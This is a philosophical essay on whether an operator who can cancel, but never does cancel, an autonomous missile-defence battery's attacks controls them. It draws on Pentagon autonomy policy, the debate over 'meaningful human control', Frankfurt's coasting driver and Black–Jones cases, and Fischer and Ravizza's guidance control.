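# Does a supervisor who could stop a weapon, but never does, control it?

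## A supervisor who never cancels an attack

Some weapons find and attack a target without waiting for anyone's approval, while a person at a console watches and can cancel the attack. Air and missile defences are the standard example. When governments or manufacturers call such a weapon supervised, they mean that this person can cancel its attacks. Most of the time, though, the person does nothing, either because the attacks look right or because nobody has looked closely. Philosophers of action and responsibility disagree about whether the power to cancel is enough for control, or whether the person's judgement must shape what the weapon does. The law and policy on these weapons often don't address the question.

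### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor cancels the attack. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can cancel an attack once the weapon is on. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents every attack in the first case and none in the second.

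The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to give operators the "ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop, operator-supervised ones to the human on the loop, and the remaining autonomous weapons to the human out of the loop.

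The match is rough, because the Pentagon counts a battery with a cancel button as a supervised kind of autonomous weapon, while the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) uses "autonomous" only for weapons that nobody can override. Miller would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons but accept some on-the-loop ones. Confusion about the rules is also common. Before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in American defence policy, although a news outlet had reported in 2021 that official policy required a human in the decision.

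Hardware alone doesn't determine a weapon's category either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril marketed as having an "operator on the loop". According to the company's chief executive in 2023, the operator still had to make the final call on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop. The loop terms describe an arrangement of machine, people and orders, so a change of orders can move a weapon to another category overnight. The official definitions may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

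### Why the weapon does not wait for approval

Militaries accept automatic fire under supervision mainly because some attacks come too fast, or with too many weapons, for a person to approve each response. The Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the targets are materiel (equipment, such as an incoming missile). A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defenders can deal with one at a time. Patriot missile batteries, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, are an example of these supervised defensive weapons.

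Miller thinks commanders ought to prefer a weapon with a human in the loop wherever one can do the job. He defends on-the-loop weapons only for combat in which requiring approval in advance would make the defence fail. His example is a prolonged attack by many crewed enemy fighter aircraft, which human controllers would be too slow to repel by directing the weapon themselves. The machine could act fast enough, but it might also mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's, and the supervisor is there to catch this sort of error.

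Designers can build in a delay to give the supervisor a chance to cancel an attack. Miller describes a weapon that selects a target, communicates the selection and then attacks automatically after an interval in which the human controller can override it. We can call this interval the *veto window*. It runs from the system's announcement of an attack to the last moment at which someone can cancel it. In that time the operator must notice the announcement, understand what the screen shows, compare it with whatever else she knows, decide and press the button, and the signal must reach the launcher. The speed of the incoming missile limits how long the window can be, regardless of how long a person needs to reach a sound judgement.

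Miller distinguishes on-the-loop weapons by what the override allows. In the most favourable case, the controllers have enough time and information to judge every target selection and every attack. In a mass attack, they cannot judge each target, but they can decide whether the weapon should start firing and can stop it at any point. Miller does not require a separate judgement about each attacker in that case. The hardest case involves a single attacker with civilians close by. An override is physically possible, but there is too little time to make an informed and reasonably reliable judgement about whether to use it, even though the danger to the civilians calls for one. Miller thinks a commander could sometimes be justified in using the weapon even then, if the attacker would otherwise kill a massive number of innocent people.

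### One operator, 500 engagements

Imagine a missile-defence battery that guards an airfield. Its commander has switched it on and set its rules for picking targets, so the operator's only contribution is her power to cancel. Each planned engagement appears on her screen, and an interceptor missile launches unless she presses a cancel button within ten seconds. Over several months the battery carries out 500 engagements, and she cancels none of them. All 500 targets really were enemy missiles, so she never had a good reason to cancel. Her ten-second windows add up to about 83 minutes.

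There are four versions of her.

- **Version A.** She watches every engagement, understands what she sees and is satisfied with it. If the battery had picked a wrong target, an airliner for instance, she would have cancelled.
- **Version B.** The button works, but she has stopped paying attention. The announcements come and go while she thinks about something else.
- **Version C.** She is as attentive as in version A and would press the button for a wrong target. Unknown to her, the console does not transmit the cancel signal to the launcher.
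- **Version D.** The button works and she is watching, but ten seconds is too short for her to tell a wrong target from a right one.

In each version, the battery's log records 500 announcements, 500 launches and no cancellations, so an inspector who had only the log could not work out which operator had been on duty. The versions differ in what would have happened if there had been a 501st target and it had been an airliner.

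| Version | Would a cancel command stop the attack? | Would she see that the target is wrong and press in time? | The 501st engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attentive, working button | Yes | Yes | She cancels it |
| B: inattentive, working button | Yes | No | She does not press, and the interceptor launches |
| C: attentive, dead button | No | Yes | She presses, and the interceptor launches anyway |
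| D: attentive, too little time | Yes | Only by a lucky guess | The interceptor launches unless she guesses right |

The middle columns show two properties that are often confused when a weapon is called "supervised". *Ability to intervene* means that a cancel command would stop the attack. It depends on the button, the wiring and the launcher, so an engineer could test for it without the operator present. *Readiness to intervene* means that the supervisor is disposed to notice a good reason to stop and to act on it in time. The operator has both in version A, only the ability in version B, and only the readiness in version C.

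Version D is a small-scale example of Miller's hardest case. The operator is no less conscientious than in version A, so readiness must depend on more than attention and good will. It also depends on what the screen shows her and how long she has to look at it. She is still able to cancel, since any cancel command she gave would work. She could cancel every engagement, or every tenth one, and those interceptors would stay in their tubes. But she cannot cancel only the wrong attacks, and cancelling all of them would leave the airfield with no defence.

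Versions A and C differ only in a connection that the operator never used, so anyone who holds that she controls the attacks in A but not in C must explain why an unused connection matters so much. Versions A and B differ only in what goes on in her mind, none of which affects the battery in either version. Anyone who holds that she controls the attacks in A but not in B must explain how those thoughts could make the difference.

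The Department of Defense's definition of a supervised weapon does not separate these cases well, because it depends on what designers built the weapon to provide. A well-designed battery still counts as supervised when its operator stops watching or a cable fails. The department's directive covers such problems separately, as failures, and the causes it lists include human error, faulty human-machine interaction and communications degradation. These resemble the defects of versions B, D and C, respectively.

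### Control, responsibility and lawfulness

Someone who asks whether the operator is "really in charge" may want to know whether she controls the attacks, whether she is morally responsible for them, or whether the arrangement that put her in that role is lawful. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Moral responsibility for an attack is different from control of the weapon. If the battery shot down an airliner in version B, many people would blame the operator for not watching. They would be blaming her for something she failed to do, which leaves open whether she was controlling the battery when it fired. The commander could share the blame without having known that this attack was under way. Miller holds that commanders who jointly decide to use an on-the-loop weapon are jointly responsible for the good or bad outcomes. He also distinguishes moral responsibility,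 which only human beings bear, from causal responsibility, which even a volcano can bear, and from institutional responsibility, including legal responsibility, which people bear because of the posts they hold.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that some kinds of legal liability, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could therefore find an operator strictly liable but not criminally responsible on the same facts.

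Whether the arrangement is lawful depends more on the weapon and how a military uses it than on the supervisor. American policy requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires a legal review of each weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement for judgement refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. People can make many of those decisions before the supervisor starts her shift, so a battery might meet the standard whether or not she controls any single launch.

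### "Meaningful human control"

Much of the diplomatic argument about these weapons concerns the phrase *meaningful human control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit the principle to Article 36, a London organisation that campaigns on weapons. The phrase came into wider use in the meetings on autonomous weapons that states have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Under the principle, people must keep a morally adequate kind of control over the use of force. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, humans should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" the relevant decisions about lethal operations. This wording links moral responsibility to control without an argument.

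Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing paper for the delegates who met in Geneva in April 2016. The paper traces the requirement to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise concerns an operator in the loop who acts without thinking, whereas the operator of the missile battery is on the loop and does not act. The paper does not say how much awareness she would need for her inaction to count as control.

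The vagueness was partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes write that "meaningful" mainly indicates that the concept needs further definition, and they list matters for negotiation, beginning with what is to be controlled. Article 36 itself had asked for control "over individual attacks", while others had used the term more broadly. Roff and Moyes list a potential for timely intervention as one element of control, where "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person. They also ask for accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, which the operator in version D cannot absorb before her time runs out. Miller finds a further ambiguity, since "meaningful" control could mean merely effective control, or control that a morally responsible person exercises and that leads to morally correct actions.

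To define the phrase, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on work on free will, particularly that of the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who used cases such as a car with two sets of controls to distinguish two kinds of control. *Guidance control* depends on how an action actually comes about, whether or not the agent could have done otherwise. *Regulative control* includes the power to make things go otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their theory on guidance control. Miller's definition of human control, however, requires the ability to do otherwise, along with an understanding of what one controls and responsiveness to moral reasons. The operator in version B still has the power to make the attack go otherwise but gives it no thought, while in version C she has lost that power without knowing it.

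## The driver coasting downhill: readiness to intervene as control

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance. If that is right, the operator in version A may control all 500 attacks without ever pressing her button.

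### The nervous climber

Frankfurt wanted to explain the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to her, which *On action and integration* presents as the defining problem of the philosophy of action. For example, a person writes a play, but her digestion and the widening of her pupils in the dark merely happen in her. Philosophers call such happenings *mere behaviour*.

When Frankfurt wrote, the leading account of action was causal. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that a movement is an intentional action only if the person's reasons cause it. In an example from *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013), someone wants to light the room and believes that flipping a switch will do it, and the onset of this want or belief causes her to flip it. Other philosophers went further and held that any movement with the right kind of mental cause is an action.

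Davidson's own example of a climber is a problem for that stronger claim. Carl, as Hendrickx (2023) calls him in *Agentially Controlled Action*, is holding the rope that keeps his friend from falling off a cliff. He grows tired and intends to let go. Horror at this intention makes him tremble, and the rope slips out of his hands. Carl's intention caused him to lose the rope, but he lost it by accident. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental state causes the right movement in the wrong way. Mattei (2025), in *Joint Guidance*, retells a similar example from Frankfurt. A man at a party intends to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, and the plan makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills.

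Both men had the intention but had lost control of their hands. Defenders of the causal theory have tried to repair it, for instance by requiring the intention to sustain and guide the movement as well as start it. Di Nucci argues that the main repairs fail. Frankfurt, more radically, proposed defining action by how the person relates to the movement while it is happening, rather than by its causes.

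### Frankfurt's two conditions

Frankfurt called this relation *guidance*. He considered behaviour purposive if some mechanism stands ready to correct it when anything interferes. The pupils' response to light is purposive, but a bodily mechanism does the correcting. A movement is an action only when the person herself guides it.

The coasting driver shows how little a supervisor may have to do to be in control. According to Frankfurt, what counts is that the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so "more or less effectively". Di Nucci quotes the full passage in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* (2011). A driver who has dozed off fails the first condition even if his brakes are perfect, and an alert driver with a severed brake line and a jammed steering wheel fails the second.

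These conditions roughly match readiness and ability to intervene. The operator meets both in version A, but lacks readiness in version B and ability in version C. Version D is harder to classify. Her button works and she is willing to press it, but like a driver with good brakes in thick fog, she cannot see when she needs to stop. It seems wrong to say that she is in a position to intervene effectively. Still, "more or less" is a loose phrase, and Frankfurt set no threshold. If ten seconds were enough for her to recognise nine out of ten wrong targets, many people would say that she met the condition.

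Both conditions concern what would have happened if the car had started to go wrong, so guidance in Frankfurt's sense depends on a counterfactual. Frankfurt's driver has the power to make things go otherwise, which Fischer and Ravizza's similarly named guidance control does not require. This brings him closer to what they call regulative control, and it is why Di Nucci thinks Frankfurt's 1978 paper conflicts with his 1969 argument that responsibility does not require alternatives.

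Di Nucci offers a reason for defining control so that a person can have it while doing nothing. If controlling were itself something we do, explaining doing in terms of controlling would be circular. Guidance avoids this because it is a passive form of control.

### From readiness to mere capacity

Hendrickx groups Frankfurt with several later philosophers as holding *mere capacity views*. All of them claim that being able to intervene in a movement when needed is enough to control it, but they describe the ability differently. Zhu (2004), in *Passive action and causalism*, defends Frankfurt's approach against causal theorists. According to Hendrickx, Zhu explains guidance by underlying structures in the agent and what they enable her to do.

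Helen Steward's version rests on the power to prevent, stop, reverse or otherwise alter a movement. A dancer does not consciously supervise every detail of her steps, but in a passage that Hendrickx quotes, Steward says that they "could at any instant have come under that direct supervision". Levy asks whether the person has the capacity and the opportunity, at that moment, to stop or continue the movement intentionally. This covers absent-minded walking and habitual toothbrushing. To pick out intentional actions, Di Nucci adds that we must be able to reasonably expect the agent to know, or find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. If my friend got a new number yesterday and I call it without knowing it is his, I have not called him intentionally, though I would have if I had recognised the number.

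These refinements change the verdict on version B. Steward and Levy designed their accounts to cover steps that nobody is thinking about, so a wandering mind does not remove the power they describe. If we applied their accounts to launches, the inattentive operator would be in control of every attack, because she could look up and press the button at any moment. Di Nucci's extra condition does not exclude her either, since we can reasonably expect a person whose job is to read a screen to know what is on it. The condition matters more in version D. If the battery shot down an airliner there, the operator would not have intentionally let it, because nobody could expect her to identify the target in ten seconds. Of these accounts, the one that requires only the power to stop is closest to the American definition of a supervised weapon, which mentions an ability to intervene but not attention.

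Alfred Mele, who defends the causal theory, attacked Frankfurt's two conditions separately. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023), a student essay, sets out both attacks. In the first, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver, Al, if he decided to intervene, but he never decides to. Mele concludes that Al coasts purposively although he is in no position to intervene. In the second, there is no demon, but Al is reckless and has resolved to keep coasting whatever happens. Mele holds that he still coasts purposively, although he is not prepared to intervene.

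The demon puts Al in the same position as the operator with the dead button in version C. Mele's verdict is plausible as a description of what Al is doing, which is coasting on purpose, but it does not follow that Al controls the car. A passenger who knew about the demon would want to get out. The operator in version C also lets each attack go ahead on purpose, but an engineer who knew about the dead button would report that the operator could not stop the battery.

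Carter answers the reckless driver example by taking "prepared" to mean only "able". If Al saw his whole family standing across the road, he would brake, whatever he had resolved earlier. But Al would brake because he is still looking at the road, whereas the operator in version B would not see the family. And if "prepared" only means "able", Frankfurt's two conditions become one, and version B counts as control after all.

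### Virtual control

The philosopher Philip Pettit used a related idea to explain why social customs last. In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) sets out Pettit's view that people usually keep to a custom because it seems the proper thing to do. Self-interest enters their thinking only when the custom becomes too burdensome. They then consider the disadvantages of breaking it, such as other people's disapproval, and usually keep to it. Until that point, self-interest has only *virtual control* of what they do. Pettit compares it to posts along the path of a rolling ball. The ball rolls straight without touching them, but they would keep it on course if it veered. A herder who rides beside her cattle and steps in only when one strays has this kind of control over the herd.

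The idea explains less than the word "control" suggests. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes explaining why a pattern arose or continues from explaining why it is resilient. The posts make the ball's path resilient, but they do not propel the ball. Similarly, the operator in version A does not explain why the battery fired at any of the 500 missiles. She helps to explain why it would not have shot down an airliner if it had targeted one. That is a good reason to employ her, but it concerns the whole run of attacks, and someone who asks who controlled attack number 212 may feel that it leaves the question unanswered.

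Hindriks doubts that Pettit's standby causes are only standing by. One of Pettit's examples is a golfer who thinks of leaving her club when the fees go up, then stays because membership is useful for business. Pettit thinks self-interest takes over at that moment. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees before they join a club, so self-interest was probably at work from the start. We can make a similar point about the herder. Unlike posts that stop a ball, she has to notice a stray before she can turn it back. Her control may be virtual, but it depends on her actually watching the herd while it walks the right way.

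### The breathing objection

Hendrickx argues that mere capacity views go wrong when something other than the person already controls a movement. The main example is breathing. Most of the time, sensors in the brainstem and near the large arteries monitor the blood, mainly for carbon dioxide. A respiratory centre in the brainstem compares the readings with what the body needs and adjusts the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribs and abdomen. None of this requires the person's participation, but she can take over whenever she likes, for example to meditate or to pause for effect in a speech. She also takes over when the automatic system falls short, as when she feels out of breath after hard exercise and deliberately breathes more deeply.

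The argument then runs as follows:

1. On a mere capacity view, a person controls a movement, and it counts as her action, if she is able to intervene when its success is at risk.
2. People are able to intervene in this way in their passive breathing.
3. So, on a mere capacity view, passive breathing is an action under the person's control.
4. But passive breathing is mere behaviour, and a bodily subsystem controls it.
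5. So the ability to intervene is not enough for control or for action.

The refinements do not help, because people can stop and resume breathing at will, as Levy requires, and we can reasonably expect them to know when they are short of breath, as Di Nucci requires. Blinking, swallowing and keeping one's posture raise the same problem.

A defender could accept that passive breathing is an action. Hendrickx objects that people would then be acting all their lives, even when sound asleep, except perhaps briefly after nearly drowning, when they lose the power to override their breathing. Di Nucci himself treats breathing as a standard example of mere behaviour. The brainstem and spinal cord can produce passive breathing by themselves, yet on this view the same breaths become a person's actions if she could intervene, even if she never does. Similarly, if the mere capacity to intervene were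 enough for control, fitting a cancel button and seating someone beside it would bring a battery's attacks under human control, even if nobody ever touched the button.

Di Nucci and Levy have suggested that our power over breathing and blinking is too limited to count, since nobody can hold her breath forever. Hendrickx replies that nobody can keep an arm raised forever either, and raising an arm is an action. A determined person could also override her automatic posture or swallowing for as long as she liked. People with phagophobia, a fear of swallowing, avoid swallowing for long periods.

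Hendrickx rejects two other ways to defend the mere capacity view. The first treats active and passive breathing as different movements, so that power over active breaths is not power over passive ones. But active and passive breaths can share a goal, use the same information and move the same muscles. They differ in their causes, and a theory that relies on causes is no longer a mere capacity view. The second requires the person to be aware that she can intervene. If she must have this in mind, then a driver who changes gear without thinking about how she would correct a slip does not control the gear change, which is absurd. If she only needs to be able to call it to mind, passive breathers meet this requirement too.

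I find no gap in this argument as applied to action.

A defender of supervised weapons could accept that the launches are not the operator's actions but argue that she controls them, as an officer controls soldiers without moving their legs. Hendrickx would answer that in breathing, the subsystem controls the movement as well as producing it. A person also feels it when her breathing fails, whereas a battery that mistakes an airliner for a missile gives the same alert as for any other target. The passive breather is therefore better placed to intervene than the operator in version B, so even someone who counts passive breathing as controlled has no reason yet to say the same of version B.

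### Control as many small interventions

Hendrickx prefers a *causal control view*, on which an agent controls a movement only by actually influencing it. Unlike older causal theories, which focused on what came before the movement, this view focuses on what the person does during it. Hendrickx draws on three philosophers. Wu argues that acting means selecting one course from many, such as which hand and grip to use for a glass of water, and that attention makes the selection possible. Buehler traces control to the executive system, which coordinates a person's other mental systems and directs attention according to her goals. Sripada describes a stream of decisions, each taking a few hundred milliseconds. They disagree about how central attention is, and Buehler regards it as neither necessary nor sufficient for controlled action, but all three describe constant small-scale activity.

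On this account, the coasting driver is actively monitoring the car, and she knows that she need not brake only because she keeps track of its speed and path. Hendrickx says she would no longer be in control if she closed her eyes or let her mind drift to an argument at work. Carl the climber lost control because his trembling overrode any decision he could make. Passive breathing involves no such decisions, and a person who starts attending to her breath begins to breathe actively.

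The daydreaming driver does not settle the dispute. When her mind drifts, she stops both attending and being prepared to intervene, so Frankfurt would also deny that she has control. A better test is someone who is ready to intervene but is not attending. Suppose the operator in version B has an alarm that sounds whenever the battery picks a wrong target, and that she would always respond in time. While the alarm is silent, she meets both of Frankfurt's conditions even if she is reading a novel, but on the causal control view she controls nothing until it sounds. Version C tests the opposite case, in which she attends but cannot intervene.

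The table applies three accounts to the original versions. All three accounts were made for a person's own movements, so applying them to launches is an analogy, though Frankfurt had already extended his to a car.

| Version | Frankfurt's two conditions | Levy's power to stop or continue | Causal control, if attention and decision are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attentive, working button | Control | Control | Control |
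| B: inattentive, working button | No control | Control | No control |
| C: attentive, dead button | No control | No control | Control |
| D: attentive, too little time | No control, unless her guesses count as effective | Control | Control |

Only version A gets the same verdict in every column.

### Is the supervisor a driver or a breather?

Frankfurt's driver presumably chose his road and destination, whereas the missile operator did not switch the battery on or write its rules. Frankfurt could not attribute the driver's control to those earlier choices, because he held that guidance does not depend on what came before the movement. A case in Mele's *Passive Action* (1997) is closer to the operator's. Members of a fraternity put a sleeping student, Peter, on a sled and push him down a snowy hill. He wakes and realises that he could slide off, turn the sled sharply, steer it, or lie still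 and pretend to be asleep. By Frankfurt's conditions, the sled is under Peter's guidance once he is alert and prepared to steer, although other people chose the hill. The operator in version A can likewise come to guide a process that her commander started.

A more serious difference is that gravity does not steer. Nothing in the car or the sled senses the route and corrects the course, so only the person on board could be the controller. In the battery, the automated system could also be the controller. Its radar corresponds to the sensors in the blood vessels, its software to the respiratory centre, and its interceptors to the muscles. In this respect the operator resembles the breather. Mattei defines guidance as a capacity and control as the successful exercise of it. The operator in version A has the capacity, so the disagreement is about whether watching and letting an attack proceed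 is a way of exercising it.

Mele would look for an intention. He argues that the driver could not be satisfied with the car's movement unless he had some desire or intention about it, and that this plausibly causes him to coast. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home. Coasting does not interfere with that, so he leaves the car alone without forming an intention to coast. Following Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions, Di Nucci adds that a failure to intervene is better explained by the lack of an intention to intervene than by any intention the person formed. On this view, versions A and B would look alike, because the operator forms no intention to cancel in either. But they differ in why she formed none. In version A she had judged the target to be right, and in version B she was thinking about something else.

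Her judgement in version A is therefore a real event that helps to explain why she did not press. It is less clear whether her judgement contributes to the launch. The interceptor would have stayed in its tube if she had pressed, but that is also true in version B. In version A the launch also depends on her judgement, but only through a button she never uses. If the connection between the button and the battery failed, she would go on watching and judging as before but would have no influence on the battery.

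This is awkward for the causal control view. If attention and decision are enough for control, the operator in version C controls 500 attacks that she could not have stopped. If they count only when they can affect the launcher, control depends partly on what would have happened if she had pressed, and Hendrickx hoped to do without facts of that kind. Hendrickx already relies on such facts in the climber case, though, where part of the explanation is that Carl could not have suppressed the trembling. It is more plausible to accept the mixture and require both an informed judgement about the target and a working connection to the launcher. Version D leaves no time for that judgement. On this view, the operator in version A controls the attacks, but the novel-reader with the perfect alarm, who satisfies Frankfurt's conditions, does not.

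## Black, Jones and the car with two sets of controls: control without alternatives

In version C, the operator judges every target and lets every attack go ahead, but her button is dead, so she could not have stopped any of them. She doesn't know this, and it makes no difference to anything she does. Nine years before he wrote about the coasting driver, Frankfurt argued that a person in this kind of position can be fully responsible for what he does, even though he had no alternative and didn't know it.

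### Four men called Jones

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action unless he could have acted differently. Both sides of the free-will debate had taken this principle for granted, and most writers now call it the *Principle of Alternative Possibilities*. Everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to rely on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch at the cafeteria. If a bully forced Kurt to do it, blaming him no longer seems appropriate. If the distant past and the laws of nature allow only one future, as determinists believe, then perhaps nobody could ever have done otherwise, and the principle would imply that nobody is responsible for anything.

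Frankfurt noticed that a bully does two things at once: he takes away Kurt's alternatives, and he makes Kurt steal. To separate the two, Frankfurt imagined a man called Jones who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat would move him, he still has alternatives and is responsible. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But suppose he would have given in to the threat, yet in fact acts only on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt holds this Jones responsible too. An opponent could reply that he was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt devised a fourth case to remove that option:

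1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand. In many later versions the action is killing a man called Smith.
2. Black watches while Jones makes up his mind. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other.
3. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to choose it and carry it out. He would use whatever method guaranteed the result, such as a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain.
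4. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it.
5. Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stepped in. Yet Jones seems as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. If that is right, the principle is false. Frankfurt argues that Black made the action unavoidable without bringing it about, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without him. Frankfurt therefore proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

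Philosophers call someone in Black's position a *counterfactual intervener*, because he would step in if events went differently but does nothing. Frankfurt added in a footnote that a machine could do Black's job. Fischer (1982) used one in *Responsibility and Control*, where Black is a neurosurgeon who leaves a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. A computer monitors Jones through the device and would make him vote for Ronald Reagan if he showed any inclination to vote for Jimmy Carter. Jones decides on his own to vote for Reagan, so the computer never intervenes. In this version a machine supervises a human, which is the reverse of the arrangement in a missile battery.

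### A driving lesson

Some critics find these stories too strange for us to learn anything from them about ordinary responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* has a more familiar case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Sally is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She steers right, and her instructor is happy to let her. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have used his own controls to make the car go right.

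Sally steers the car, but she could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains the point by comparing two cars without an instructor. The first works normally, and he turns right but could have turned left. The second has a hidden fault. Its steering works when he turns right, but if he tried to go any other way, the car would veer right along the same path. In both cars he forms an intention, signals and turns the wheel, and the second car's fault never comes into play. He therefore has guidance control of both cars, but regulative control only of the first. In Fischer's terms, he controls the faulty car but does not have control *over* it.

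Guidance requires more than causing a movement. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, says that a driver does not guide the car if a sneeze or spasm sends it to the right. Regulative control requires more than the possibility of a different outcome. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Precis of Responsibility and Control* (2000), call it "a kind of dual power of free action". A driver who has it can freely turn either right or left.

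The driving lesson does not refute the Principle of Alternative Possibilities by itself, because Sally could have decided to go left and could have tried. The same is true of a much older case from John Locke. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes up, finds a person he has longed to see, and stays willingly. He could not have left, but he could have tried the door. Fischer concedes that a defender of the principle might base responsibility on such remaining options, which is why Frankfurt's Black controls the decision as well as the outcome. For weapons, the driving lesson is more useful than Frankfurt's case, because the instructor's controls act on the car rather than on Sally's mind, just as a cancel button acts on the launch.

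### What guidance control requires

Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or, in an abnormal case, electrical stimulation of the brain.

*Reasons-responsiveness* is the property of a decision process that it would yield a different result if there were good reason for one. To test for it, we keep the process the same and vary the reasons. Fischer distinguishes three grades:

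- **Weak:** in at least one possible scenario, the agent has a reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- **Moderate:** the agent must also recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern.
- **Strong:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise it, choose accordingly and act on the choice.

A learner who would brake for one pedestrian, but would see no reason to brake for five, passes the weak test and fails the moderate one. Another learner, who knows she ought to keep to the speed limit but drives too fast because she is late, fails the strong test but can pass the moderate one. If responsibility required passing the strong test, nobody could blame her for speeding against her better judgement.

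A counterfactual intervener seems to make an agent fail even the weak test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo while a demonic Jerry Garcia stands ready to make him continue if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix asked Zappa to play the guitar instead, Zappa would want to, but Garcia would prevent it. So with Garcia there, Zappa cannot respond to a good reason. Fischer solves this by testing only the mechanism that produces the playing. Garcia is not part of that mechanism, so we leave him out, and Zappa would then pick up the guitar if Hendrix asked. We use other scenarios to learn what the actual mechanism is like, and Zappa does not need to be able to bring those scenarios about.

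The mechanism must also belong to the agent. A hypnotist or a secret brain implant could make someone behave in a way that was sensitive to reasons, but the process would not be that person's own. Fischer (2006) argues in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. As they grow up, they come to believe that their choices affect the world and that they are fair targets for other people's moral reactions.

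Missiles and cars add a further stage, because a bodily movement has to produce an effect in the world. Suppose that an agent moves her body in way *B* through a mechanism of type *M*, and that this causes a consequence *C* through a process of type *P*. Fischer calls the sequence responsive if there is some other movement *B\** such that:

1. in some possible scenario in which an *M*-type mechanism operates, she has reason to make movement *B\** and makes it; and
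2. if she made movement *B\**, a *P*-type process followed, and no new triggering event occurred, then *C* would not occur.

A triggering event is one that would start a separate chain of causes leading to *C*, such as the instructor grabbing the controls. For Sally, *B* is turning the wheel to the right, *B\** is turning it to the left, and *C* is the car's going right. She would turn left if she had a good reason, and the car would then go left if the instructor did nothing. So she has guidance control of the right turn, even though the instructor would in fact have intervened if she had turned left.

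This test deliberately leaves out the person who stands by. That makes sense when we want to know whether Sally guides the car, but we cannot use the test to work out what the instructor is doing. He makes no movement that we could compare with *B*, so we would have to ask about his failure to move, which requires an account of omissions.

### Roles in the missile battery

In the battery, the automated system takes the place of Jones or Sally, and the operator takes the place of Black or the instructor.

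| | Frankfurt's case | Driving lesson | Battery, version A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what carries out the action | Jones | Sally | The automated system |
| Who stands by | Black | The instructor | The operator |
| What would prompt an intervention | Jones is about to decide against the action | Sally is about to steer another way | The system picks a wrong target |
| What the intervention would do | Force the decision and the action | Force a right turn | Cancel the launch |
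| What the person standing by does | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can whoever or whatever acts bear moral responsibility? | Yes | Yes | No |

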